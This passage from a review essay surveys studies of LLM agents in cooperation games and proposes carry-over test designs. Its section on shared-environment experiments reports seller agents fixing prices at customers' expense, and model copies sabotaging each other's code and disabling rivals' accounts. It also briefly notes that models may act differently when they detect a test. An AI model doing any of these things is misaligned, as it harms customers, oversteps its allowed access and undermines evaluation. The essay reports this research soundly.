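- Reputation: players meet a new partner each round and see that partner's recent record. In a fuller version, they also see the records of the partner's earlier partners, and so on.
- Mediation: players can leave their decision to a mediator whose plan everyone knows. The mediator might cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone.
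- Contracts: players agree on payments to each other that depend on what each of them does.

The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use.

In a Nash equilibrium, no player gains by changing only their own choice. Tewolde and colleagues prove that if another outcome would give every player more than such an equilibrium, each of the four mechanisms can support the better payoffs in a subgame perfect equilibrium. Repetition and the fuller version of reputation also need a high enough probability of another round. Under repetition, the minimum probability for Friedman's punishment to work is between 0.25 and 0.63 in these four games, so 0.8 is enough. But universal defection remains an equilibrium under every mechanism, so the theorem doesn't predict what the models will do.

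The researchers ran every match-up three times and collected over 50,000 decisions. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Average score with all six models equally common | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.321 | – |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.227 | – |
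| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without a mechanism, the newer models almost always defected, whether or not they used a reasoning step. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games. The newer models had been told to be selfish, so defecting was the correct play, and it is weak evidence that they would exploit a partner without that instruction.

Contracts did best partly because they can remove the dilemma. Tewolde and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma has payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. If both players sign a contract that makes anyone who defects pay the other 2, defecting against a cooperator brings 1 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector brings 2 instead of 0. Each player then does better by cooperating, whatever the other does, so they don't need to trust each other. One good proposal was often enough, because the other models usually accepted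 it.

Reputation was the least effective mechanism, and more information made it even less effective. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that the models may have struggled to interpret long histories without a shared norm for judging them. Tewolde also cautions that the study compared particular versions of each mechanism, and that others could change the ranking.

The last column shows what would happen if users gradually switched to the models that earn more. The calculation uses the results of match-ups already played, so no model learns during it. GPT-4o disappears when there is no mechanism, because the other models exploit it. When there is a mechanism, models that cooperate well with each other take over. The near-perfect scores therefore describe a population that no longer includes the weaker partners, and an open market where new agents keep arriving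 may never reach that state.

### Does reasoning make models free-ride?

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven agents play a public goods game without giving them a goal. The game lasted fifteen rounds, with 20 new tokens each round and a multiplier of 1.6 on contributions. At the start of each round, the agents chose between a group whose members could reward and punish each other and one whose members could not. If all seven joined the same group, a contributor got back only 0.23 tokens for each token contributed.

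| Model | Average contribution (out of 20) | Share of contributions of 5 tokens or less |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

The bottom five rows show reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They contributed less than the other models, and the two o1 models often free-rode. People contributed 18.3 tokens on average in the human experiment on which the researchers based their design.

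It's less clear that reasoning caused the free-riding. o3-mini contributed more on average when it reasoned more, although the researchers could afford only one run of it at the high setting and one run of o1-preview. All five reasoning results come from OpenAI models, so OpenAI's training methods could explain part of the difference.

The models preferred rewards to punishments, while people punished more than they rewarded. In this game, a reward moves one token from one player to another, so the group loses nothing, while a punishment costs one token and destroys three. The models' preference for rewards could be valuable in a carry-over game, where destroyed tokens can no longer grow.

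### Differences between developers and generations

Affonso's 25 models played auctions and coordination games in similar ways, but in cooperation games they cooperated anywhere from 1.5 per cent of the time (GPT-5 Nano) to 71.5 per cent (Claude Opus 4.6). Newer models were not consistently more or less cooperative:

| Family | Older model | Middle model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Mini models | GPT-4o Mini, 50.3% | GPT-4.1 Mini, 38.5% | GPT-5 Mini, 6.3% |
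| Google's Flash models | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 8.3% | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.5% | Gemini 3 Flash, 56.8% |

OpenAI's larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 per cent of the time, so the decline may be limited to the company's small models. From GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini, cooperation fell to about an eighth of its earlier level, and defection rose from about 50 to 94 per cent. Affonso therefore overstates the effect on users by claiming that an organisation that made this switch would get a model that defects 33 times as often.

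Some of the other differences, such as the gap in cooperation between the larger Claude models (69 to 72 per cent) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (39 per cent), may be partly due to their opponents. Unlike the larger models, the smaller ones played each other as well as fixed strategies. This matters if a model's cooperation depends on what its opponent does. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 per cent of the time after its opponent cooperated, but only 4.5 per cent of the time after its opponent defected.

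These results are also out of date. GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini are several generations old, and developers have since released stronger models than Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro. Cooperation changed so much from one generation to the next that the percentages are a poor guide to current models.

### The same game in different units

In theory, multiplying every payoff by the same positive number does not change how a player who cares only about the payoffs behaves. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tests whether it changes how language models behave.

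In one study, two copies of a model played a prisoner's dilemma for ten rounds, and the prompt told them the number of rounds. The payoffs were penalties in a criminal interrogation. Each player received 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received 0 and the other player received 10. The researchers multiplied these penalties by ten factors, from 0.01 to 1,000. They ran 10,000 games in five languages, telling each agent either that it was cooperative or that it was selfish.

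| Model | Lowest cooperation rate at any scale | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |

All five models changed their behaviour with the size of the penalties by more than chance would explain, but in different ways. Grok 4.20 mostly defected when the penalties were tiny and mostly cooperated at the original scale, while Qwen3 cooperated slightly less as the penalties grew. Behaviour changed most among the small penalties, many of which were fractions. The models showed no common pattern between the original scale and the largest one.

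Instructions could also have the opposite of their intended effect. When no penalty was above 1, all five models cooperated more if the prompt called them selfish than if it called them cooperative. Grok and Qwen3 did this at every scale. Han and colleagues don't know why. One possible reason is that a "cooperative" suspect is one who talks to the police, which counts as defection in this game. But that wouldn't explain why Claude and Gemini followed the instruction as intended when the penalties were larger.

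These results complicate any test of growth. In the carry-over game, a player's holdings can rise from 20 tokens to more than 1,000, so a model that changes its behaviour may be responding to larger numbers instead of new incentives. Researchers can check this by comparing the last round, when each player holds about 769 tokens after nine rounds of full contribution, with a single-round game in which everyone starts with that amount. If a model plays the two differently, the size of the numbers can't be the reason.

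### Which tests include growth

In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) use the phrase "dynamic payoffs" for a public goods game in which three agents each contribute 10 or keep it. The payoffs are dynamic only in that a program calculates them from that round's choices, whereas the researchers' earlier software looked them up in a two-player table. The game stays the same from round to round however much the agents contribute, so there is no growth, although the phrase can suggest it.

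Huynh and colleagues varied the multiplier between games. Their models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large (all now outdated), cooperated more when it was higher. Players who care about either themselves or the group would be expected to do the same, since a contributor loses 6.33 with a multiplier of 1.1 but only 0.33 with a multiplier of 2.9. The result doesn't show whether the models would contribute now to raise the multiplier later.

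The table compares the five studies:

| | Do resources carry over? | Does a shared stock persist? | Does cooperation raise later returns? | Do players know when the game ends? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tewolde and colleagues, repetition | No | No | No | No, there is always an 80% chance of another round |
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | No, 20 new tokens each round | No | No | The prompt numbers the rounds; there are 15 |
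| Affonso | No | No | Only in the two centipede games | Yes, usually 10 rounds |
| Han and colleagues | No | No | No, the scale is fixed within a game | Yes, 10 rounds |
| Huynh and colleagues | No | No | No, the multiplier is fixed within a game | Yes, 10 rounds |

A few features of these tests resemble growth but don't raise the payoff from mutual cooperation over time. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game, agents keep the tokens they earn in an account but can contribute only from the 20 they receive each round. Affonso's commons game has a resource of 100 units that collapses if the players harvest more than 70, but what is left doesn't carry over to the next round. In Tewolde and colleagues' games, a good reputation lasts and may persuade later partners to cooperate, but mutual cooperation is worth no more with a trusted partner than with a stranger.

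The criticism that standard tests miss growth is therefore largely correct for these five studies. Other researchers have tested agents in games where resources carry over, but readers can learn almost nothing from these five about how a model behaves as a partnership becomes more valuable.

An average cooperation rate can hide the difference even when the model's behaviour doesn't change. Suppose one player keeps everything only in round 1 of a ten-round public goods game and another does so only in round 10, while their partners always contribute. Both cooperate 90 per cent of the time, and with fresh endowments both earn 312.5 tokens. With carry-over, the early free-rider ends up with about 1,057 tokens and the late one with about 1,634. The late defection reduces each partner's total earnings by 2.5 per cent with fresh endowments, but it reduces their final wealth by 25 per cent with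 carry-over.

Researchers could still use fixed-payoff tests to learn something about games in which the stakes rise whatever the players do. In theory, a game with a 60 per cent chance of another round and stakes that grow by half each round poses the same problem as a game with a 90 per cent chance of another round and fixed stakes. Researchers could therefore vary the chance of another round instead of the stakes.

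Tewolde and colleagues set the probability of another round in the prisoner's dilemma at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and found that repetition worked about equally well at each level. Cooperation is an equilibrium in that game when the probability is at least 0.5, so it was an equilibrium in all three cases. Probabilities on either side of 0.5 would better test whether models respond to the prospect of future rounds. Even then, models that react to the units may treat the two games differently.

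### Whether to keep using toy games

Adding growth would not solve every problem with these tests. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Elena Tilli argues that more experiments with toy dilemmas can't provide robust evidence about how advanced agents will behave in the real world. (The foundation supports research on cooperation involving AI systems.)

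Simple games leave out much of what matters in practice, while complicated ones make it hard to distinguish willingness to cooperate from general ability. Models also respond to wording that has nothing to do with the incentives, and the famous games are probably in their training data. An agent that isn't good at pursuing goals may look cooperative by accident, which could be falsely reassuring. A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

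The evidence on payoff scaling supports the point about wording. The concern about incompetence is now weaker, at least for strong models. Most of the models in *CoopEval* defected when defecting gave them a higher payoff, cooperated much more when a mechanism made cooperation worthwhile, and usually gave self-interested reasons. Gemini 3 Pro's sudden switch to defection in round 10 also looks strategic. But more capable models may also be better at recognising tests, and a game about choosing J or F looks nothing like the work most agents do.

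Tilli proposes that researchers study the properties of agents instead. They would measure to what extent an agent has a property and, separately, how that property affects what happens when agents interact. These properties cover agents' motives, understanding of themselves and others, communication and commitments, response to norms, and strategic ability. Examples include how an agent discounts later rewards, whether it keeps commitments at a cost to itself, and how easily others can exploit it. A related conference abstract, *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, distinguishes properties that researchers can observe in a single agent from those that appear only when it interacts with others.

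This approach could help researchers study growth. They might test whether an agent understands compounding, how much it values later rewards, and whether it keeps a promise as the gain from breaking it rises. They could then predict how it would play the carry-over game and check the prediction. Tilli considers this kind of hypothesis testing a good use of simulated games.

An agent's properties, such as patience, may be no more stable than its cooperation rate. If changing the units of the payoffs makes a model cooperate more, it might also make the model seem more patient. Researchers would have to measure each property in many settings, and Tilli acknowledges that the results could depend on how they define the property.

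Simple games are useful here because theory makes exact predictions about them. Han and colleagues could identify the effect of scale only because scale should not affect a player who cares only about the payoffs. Researchers can also change one rule of a simple game while holding everything else fixed, and repeat the test thousands of times. The carry-over game keeps these advantages because it adds one rule to the standard game and has a known equilibrium. The lack of growth in standard games is therefore a reason to use a wider range of simple games, even if researchers also need more realistic tests.

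### Agents that work in a shared environment

Some developers have begun to test groups of agents on tasks closer to real work. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes several such experiments with Claude models, and some simpler games.

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where agents could communicate, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their earnings. Copies of one model often make similar choices, and in another experiment 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for their part of a software project.

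This similarity affects the small-doubt argument for the carry-over game. A selfish player who judges each partner separately needs a 30 per cent chance that each is a conditional cooperator. If the partners are copies that always behave alike, a 2.7 per cent chance that they are conditional cooperators is enough. However, if all four players are copies and all keep their tokens in the last round, none of them gains by doing so, and each ends up with a third less than they could have had.

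Anthropic also had between three and eight agents sell the same product, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct communication, they still matched each other's prices to the penny. The sellers cooperated successfully, but at customers' expense, so a higher cooperation score isn't always a better result. Anthropic doesn't describe any way for the sellers to reinvest their profits.

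Agents can also fight over a shared project. Anthropic had three copies of a model rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The copies sabotaged each other's work, and some disabled the others' accounts. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 per cent of its 120 runs, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unsettled. An agent that locks out its rivals can keep what it has taken, much like a partner in Delgado-Vega and Lee's model. But the program didn't become more valuable to control over time, so the experiment can't show whether a growing prize makes such conflicts more likely.

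Other experiments come closer to a shared stock. Groups of 10 to 80 agents spent twelve hours building a computer game in a common code repository, and all the games were poor. In the largest groups, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes, but few became part of the game. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got more of their changes accepted, mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared a lot of code and got most of its changes accepted.

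Cooperation could have growing returns in Anthropic's experiment because code persists and later agents can build on it. But Anthropic measured how much code the agents shared and didn't report whether earlier work made later work more productive. The agents also had a common goal and nothing to gain by holding back, so the experiment tested coordination more than resistance to free-riding.

In the experiment with the clearest measure of progress, 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. They shared a forum, built their own tools and learned to specialise. A group running on Mythos Preview found 266 flaws while producing 27 million tokens (units of text), and agents working independently found 21 with 6.5 million. The group found about three times as many flaws per token, but roughly half of its flaws were outside the parts of the code that the independent agents had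 been told to search. Within those parts, the two methods seemed comparable.

The group found flaws at a roughly constant rate, but its tools and experience may still have made it steadily more productive. Agents probably find the easiest flaws first, so better tools could have made up for the remaining flaws being harder to find. Anthropic could separate the two effects by giving one group's tools to new agents and comparing their results on fresh code with those of new agents that start without any tools from earlier groups.

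## How AI agents play when gains carry over

A few studies let the results of one round affect the next. In some, agents keep and reinvest their own wealth, while in others they add to a common fund or draw on a shared resource.

### Gifts that double

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) reports one of the first such games. Its models are long out of date, so the results matter mainly as history. Twelve copies of one model start with 10 units each and play 12 rounds, keeping what they hold from one round to the next. In every round the researchers pair the agents at random, and one agent in each pair, the donor, can give up any number of units. The other receives twice as many. Donors and recipients then swap roles and get new partners.

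Gains become private wealth that agents can donate again. If every donor gives everything, the agents finish with an average of 30,720 units. If every donor gives half, the average is about 394, and if nobody gives, it stays at 10.

A donor gets nothing back from the gift itself and never meets the same recipient again. A selfish agent therefore has reason to give only if a good record makes later donors give it more. Donors see how much the recipient last gave, how much the agent who received that gift had given before, and so on, up to three rounds back. The agents don't know how many rounds there are, so they can't use backward induction from a known final round.

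After the last round, the richer half of the agents survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and write their own, and every agent starts the next game with 10 units. Vallinder and Hughes ran this process for ten generations, five times with each model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to cooperate in three of its five runs. Gemini 1.5 Flash improved in several runs before cooperation collapsed, and GPT-4o's holdings declined slightly in all five runs.

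In another version, donors could also punish a recipient by giving up units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Claude's agents ended up richer with this option but hardly ever used it. Gemini's agents used it in 14 per cent of encounters and ended up much poorer.

In Claude's three successful runs, the first generation gave away an average of 50, 53 and 54 per cent of its units. In the two failed runs, it gave away 44 and 47 per cent. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a society needs a minimum level of early generosity to avoid mutual defection. Compounding could produce such a threshold, but five runs are weak evidence for it. Even if early generosity made no difference, the two failed runs would have the two lowest starting levels by chance one time in ten.

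It is also unclear whether selection drove the improvement. Claude's new agents may have written more generous strategies than their predecessors regardless of which agents survived. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) addresses this problem by adding a condition without selection, though in a different setting. Vallinder and Hughes also told the agents that the best-performing half would survive, which gave them a reason to outdo each other as well as to get rich.

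Changing the multiplier from 2 to 1.5 or 3 had little effect on the differences between models. But a higher multiplier raises the immediate value of each gift as well as speeding up growth, so this doesn't isolate the effect of compounding. Later researchers have mostly adapted the game instead of repeating it with newer models. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), for example, studies gossip among self-interested agents in a donation game where the cost and benefit of a gift are fixed, which removes the growth.

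### A tripled pot with carry-over

*Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a game closer to the carry-over game that Gächter and colleagues designed for people. Ten agents start with 10 tokens each and choose what share of their wealth to put into a pot. The researchers triple the pot and divide it equally, so the marginal per-capita return is 0.3. The game lasts ten rounds, and wealth carries over from one round to the next.

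The study tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 in groups with zero, one or two programmed agents that always contributed everything. The models saw either each agent's contribution or only the average, and their prompts described the game as either lasting ten rounds or continuing indefinitely. Each combination was run three times, for a total of 108 sessions.

Without the programmed agents, the models typically started by contributing about 55 per cent of their wealth and then contributed less. In the baseline of the statistical analysis, the share fell by about 3 percentage points a round. Adding one programmed agent that always gave was almost enough to stop the decline, and with two, the share rose by about 1 point a round. Showing everyone's contributions helped about as much as adding one such agent. GPT-4.1's contributions started highest and fell fastest, while Gemini's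 tended to rise over time.

The programmed agents alone did not make contributing profitable. If the other models keep everything, a contributed token returns 0.3 tokens to the contributor and 0.3 to each programmed agent, which contributes them again. With one programmed agent, the contributor gets back at most 0.43 tokens over the whole game, and with two at most 0.75. With three, a token contributed four rounds before the end would return 1.03. No group in the experiment had more than two programmed agents, so a purely selfish model had reason to contribute only if it expected other models to respond.

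Hu and colleagues asked the models to predict what the others would contribute, and compared these predictions with the models' own contributions. With programmed agents present, models contributed less relative to their predictions, which Hu and colleagues interpret as free-riding and a decline in moral preference. Some of this difference may be arithmetic. If seven partners contribute half of their wealth and two contribute everything, the average is 61 per cent. A model that predicts this correctly and still contributes half is 11 percentage points below its prediction without having become less generous.

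After round 10, each model played a single round with nine strangers and no programmed agents, carrying over only a summary of its beliefs. Having played with generous agents made no significant difference overall. DeepSeek contributed about 4 tokens out of 10, Gemini remained generous and GPT-4.1 contributed very little. GPT-4.1 contributed more only if it had previously played with two programmed agents and contributions had been visible.

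Hu and colleagues conclude that the models had complied with a norm without adopting it. But the last game also removed future rounds and carry-over, which left no selfish reason to contribute. A model that responded only to incentives would change its behaviour in the same way, whatever it had learned about norms.

Every session of the main game had carry-over, so the study can't show whether compounding slowed or sped up the decline. People in Maastricht also started at about 55 per cent and then contributed less, and contributions decline in standard games too. The size of the numbers may also have influenced the agents, because models can respond to the scale of payoffs alone. If everyone had contributed everything, each agent would have gone from 10 tokens to 590,490.

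### Contributions that build towards a target

In a collective-risk game, contributions accumulate but private wealth doesn't. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, gave six players 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, each player contributed 0, 2 or 4 units to a common fund. If the fund ended below the target of 120 units, everyone lost their remaining units with a probability the players knew. An equal split of the target was 20 units each, or 2 per round.

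An early contribution protects nobody by itself. Suppose the fund holds 118 units in the last round, and whether it reaches its target of 120 depends on a player with 22 units left. If missing the target carries a 90 per cent risk of losing any remaining units, contributing 2 units leaves the player with 20 for certain, while refusing leaves 2.2 on average. The returns therefore rise as the fund approaches 120, and further contributions are worth nothing once it gets there.

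The researchers ran groups of six copies of a model at eleven levels of risk, from 0% to 100%. The best possible result averaged 25.5 units per player.

| Model | Groups that reached the target | Average payoff | Contribution at zero risk | Contribution at zero risk, told that only its own payoff matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 18.9 | 20.9 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 100% | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 |
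| GPT-5.6 Luna | 70% | 19.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3 235B | 2% | 10.9 | 18.0 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 100% | 5.0 | 37.4 | 36.7 |

At zero risk, contributing helps nobody, yet four of the five models contributed about as much as they did at other risk levels. Telling the models to care only about their own payoff mostly stopped this, except in Grok. Even then, only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and an equal share at high risk. So a high success rate doesn't show that a model understands why it should contribute.

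Qwen3 typically contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, so its groups almost always missed the target. Defecting in the last round could make a player lose nearly everything in this game, although it is the selfish choice in many others. Qwen3 stopped as often when its contribution was needed as when it wasn't, so it seems to have been responding to the round number. Defection in the last round of a carry-over game is therefore not enough to show that a model has reasoned backwards.

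One such partner can cause a group with no margin for error to miss its target. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen3 agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games.

Huynh and colleagues also had each model play with five scripted partners. The models played optimally in only 186 of 1,000 games, always because the best response happened to be the equal share. They didn't know that their partners followed a script, so some early contributions may have been sensible attempts to learn how the partners would behave. Such attempts can't explain why Qwen3 and Grok kept contributing after the outcome was settled, but those models may have miscalculated the running total, which the prompt didn't show.

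The effect of selection depended on the size of the population. The agent that contributes least in a group keeps the most, so imitation in a population of six agents favoured Qwen3. At a risk of 90 per cent, populations selected this way reached the target in 47 per cent of games, compared with 76 per cent when a model was chosen at random. In a population of thirty agents that formed groups at random, selection favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk. The donor game selects its survivors from one small population, so it may also reward agents for doing better than their neighbours at the group's expense.

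### A resource that grows back

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five agents share a resource such as the fish in a lake. The lake starts with 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents choose privately how much to catch and then discuss the results. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, but if the stock falls below 5 tons it collapses for good. The group can catch 50 tons every month without reducing the stock.

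In a depleted lake, a ton of fish that an agent leaves behind becomes two. If the five agents later catch both tons and share them equally, each gets 0.4 tons, which is close to the marginal per-capita return in the four-player public goods game. But the lake starts full, so cooperation can prevent or reverse a decline but can't raise the stock above its starting level.

Each agent could catch 120 tons of fish over twelve months without depleting the lake, but only 20 if the group emptied it in the first month. GPT-4o did best. Its agents averaged 66 tons, or the equivalent in two similar scenarios, and kept the resource going to the end in 8 of 15 runs. Seven of the thirteen models in the main comparison did hardly better than if they had emptied the lake at once. When a selfish newcomer joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the share of runs in which the resource lasted to the end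 fell from 53 to 33 per cent.

Piatti and colleagues attribute most failures to poor reasoning about long-term consequences. Agents lasted longer when the prompt described what would happen if everyone took as much as they did. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, found that large models could sustain the resource with or without this hint, while smaller ones failed without it. They also found that stronger models could lead weaker ones in the same group to behave more sustainably. An agent's failure in GovSim may therefore be due more to poor foresight than to a lack of goodwill.

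Several later studies change the rules of this kind of game. *Theory of Scene* (2026) removes the discussion and the hint. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), one agent has the right to take everything that remains. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) lets five agents write their rules as short programs and vote on them. When the fishery couldn't support everyone, the agents readily drafted rules that would remove members but almost never passed them.

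The most useful variations for studying growth change the growth rate itself. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) multiplies the stock by a random factor between 1 and 3 each cycle, so agents can't count on a fixed return from restraint. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) compares slow-growing and fast-growing resources. When the resource grew fast, DeepSeek-R1 adjusted how much fishing it proposed and later cautiously raised it, while GPT-4o's proposals hardly changed.

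*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) uses a game in which cooperation takes work as well as restraint. In each of 30 rounds, four agents choose whether to harvest apples or clean up pollution. Without enough cleaning, the apples stop growing. An agent that cleans gives up its share of that round's harvest, so it gives up more when there are more apples. The four labs faced a similar problem when they had to stop using their technology in order to improve it.

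### The closest thing to a comparison

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini in both a public goods game with fixed payoffs and a game with a regrowing stock. The models wrote strategies, some selfish and some for the collective good, and turned them into short programs rather than choosing their moves round by round.

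In the stock game, the programs responded mostly to how much of the stock was left and less to what the others had done, as players do in a Markov equilibrium. Willis and colleagues then simulated users who copied the model and attitude of more successful users. In the table, 0 is the worst possible result for the group and 100 the best.

| Group size | Fixed public goods game | Regrowing stock |
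|---|---|---|
| 4 | 65 | 91 |
| 64 | 4 | 15 |

Groups did better with the regrowing stock, but the two games differ in more than regrowth. With four players, each player gets 2 points per round in both games if everyone cooperates. A single player gains 0.5 points by defecting in the public goods game and 2 points by defecting when the stock is full. If all four defect at once, they still get 1 point each per round in the public goods game, but they permanently destroy the stock in the other game. The difference in results could come from the regrowth, the threat of collapse or the one-round payoffs.

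### Trade and shared research

Other tests from 2026 are closer to real work. In *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), six agents ran the farms, roasters and retailers of a coffee supply chain for 90 simulated days, each trying to maximise its own net income. The most successful models charged higher prices, and the best one also paid much less for its supplies. A firm's income can therefore reflect hard bargaining as well as good cooperation. To study growing returns, researchers would need to track the six firms' combined income and test whether early deals made later ones more valuable.

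*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) compared 41 open models in six cooperation games and then in scientific work. None of the games let players reinvest their earnings. In the scientific task, four small teams analysed a dataset one after another and wrote a report. Later teams built on the files of earlier ones, and all four drew on one budget for their text.

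Kumar and colleagues found that models taking more from a shared pool in one game wrote less accurate, less complete and lower-quality reports, even after the researchers accounted for general ability. Models that contributed more to their group's pot in the public goods game wrote reports that scored higher for quality but lower for accuracy and completeness. The separate effects are uncertain because the study had only 41 models and many related measures. Still, the results give little reason to assume that a model that contributes generously in a standard public goods game will be a good research partner.

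Their scientific task has a shared stock, because each team's work remains available to the next. But the teams share a goal, and no agent profits by leaving the work to others. *Science Utopia?* (2026) simulates a research community in which agents also have their own careers. They choose collaborators, publish, cite each other and compete for funding, so success can affect the resources they have later. Researchers could use this simulation to test growing returns by comparing it with a version in which funding doesn't depend on earlier work.

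### Designing a fair comparison

To isolate the effect of growth, researchers would have to run one game with and without it and leave everything else the same. The four-player public goods game with a multiplier of 1.5 is a good candidate. Each group would play ten rounds of one of these versions:

- Fresh endowments: agents get 20 new tokens every round and bank what they earn.
- Carry-over: agents get 20 tokens at the start and can contribute whatever they hold.
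- Rising endowments: agents get 20 new tokens in round 1, 30 in round 2, 45 in round 3 and so on, and bank what they earn.

In all three versions, a contributed token returns 0.375 tokens to the contributor in that round. The third has large numbers like the second, but contributions don't affect later rounds. If agents play the second and third alike, they may simply be reacting to the numbers. If only carry-over changes their behaviour, the effect probably comes from reinvestment. (The match would be closer if each agent in the third version received the number of tokens that a counterpart in the carry-over game actually held.)

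A first test should use three scripted partners that always contribute everything. The agent should know this and have the goal of ending with as many tokens as possible. Its best plan is then a matter of calculation:

| Rounds in which the agent contributes everything | Fresh endowments | Carry-over | Rising endowments |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 425 | 425 | 4,817 |
| First eight | 325 | 1,738 | 4,201 |
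| All ten | 300 | 1,153 | 3,400 |

A selfish agent should never contribute in the first or third version. With carry-over, it should contribute everything until two rounds remain, by the same calculation as for human players. An agent that contributes nothing throughout the carry-over game is short-sighted as well as selfish. One that defects only in round 10 ends with 1,634 tokens and may be following the familiar rule of defecting in the last round. An agent that contributes in all ten rounds ends with 585 fewer tokens than the best plan would give it, either out of generosity or by mistake.

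Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, offer tools for telling such explanations apart. They have language models play games of one to five rounds with scripted partners, and the prompt states the partners' rule. They use a model's choices to estimate what it values, how much it discounts later outcomes and how often it looks only one round ahead. They also allow for a habit of repeating the last move and for random lapses. Their players receive new tokens every round, but researchers could fit a similar statistical model to the carry-over game.

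The scripted partners test whether an agent understands compounding. To test whether agents cooperate with each other, researchers would use partners that stop contributing after a defection, groups of copies, and groups of different models. If all the agents are selfish, know this about each other, and know which round is last, theory predicts zero contributions in all three versions. Any difference between the versions would then have to come from doubts about the partners, other motives, or mistakes.

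Each version should also be run with an unknown end, which is harder to arrange when gains carry over. Suppose the chance of another round is always the same, and agents score what they hold when the game stops. With full contribution, wealth grows by half each round, so the expected score is infinite if that chance is two-thirds or more. A smaller chance keeps the expected score finite, but games then last fewer than three rounds on average. Lowering the multiplier to 1.1 in all versions would allow a 90 per cent chance of another round, or ten rounds on average. Researchers could instead keep the number of rounds secret, as Vallinder and Hughes did, but each model would then play according to its own guess of the number.

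### What to measure

Researchers can compare versions by the share of tokens that agents contribute, but they need to report it for each round, because an average hides when agents defect. The round of the first defection also helps show this timing, as long as researchers decide in advance how large a cut in contributions counts as defection and separately record the agents that never defect.

Final wealth shows how much growth a group achieved, but compounding exaggerates the differences between groups. In the donor game, agents that always give half of their units reach only 1.3 per cent of the maximum. On a logarithmic scale, where 0 means no growth and 100 the fastest possible growth, they score 46. The logarithmic score better reflects how cooperative a group was throughout the game, while the raw total shows how much wealth it lost through lapses in cooperation.

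Inequality should be measured alongside a group's total, which doesn't show how the tokens are divided. With carry-over, a group in which everyone contributes 45 per cent ends ten rounds with about 609 tokens. A group in which three agents contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing ends with about 619, of which the free-rider holds 69 per cent. Researchers should compare whole groups, as in the human experiments, and would need many of them.

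### What could go wrong

An agent may miscalculate how fast tokens grow, so the prompt should show current holdings and group totals, and some runs should let agents use a calculator. Researchers can ask an agent which plan would earn more, but an agent that answers correctly may not act on its answer. In the collective-risk study, three of the five models mostly identified the better plan at both low and high risk, yet contributed almost the same amount in each case.

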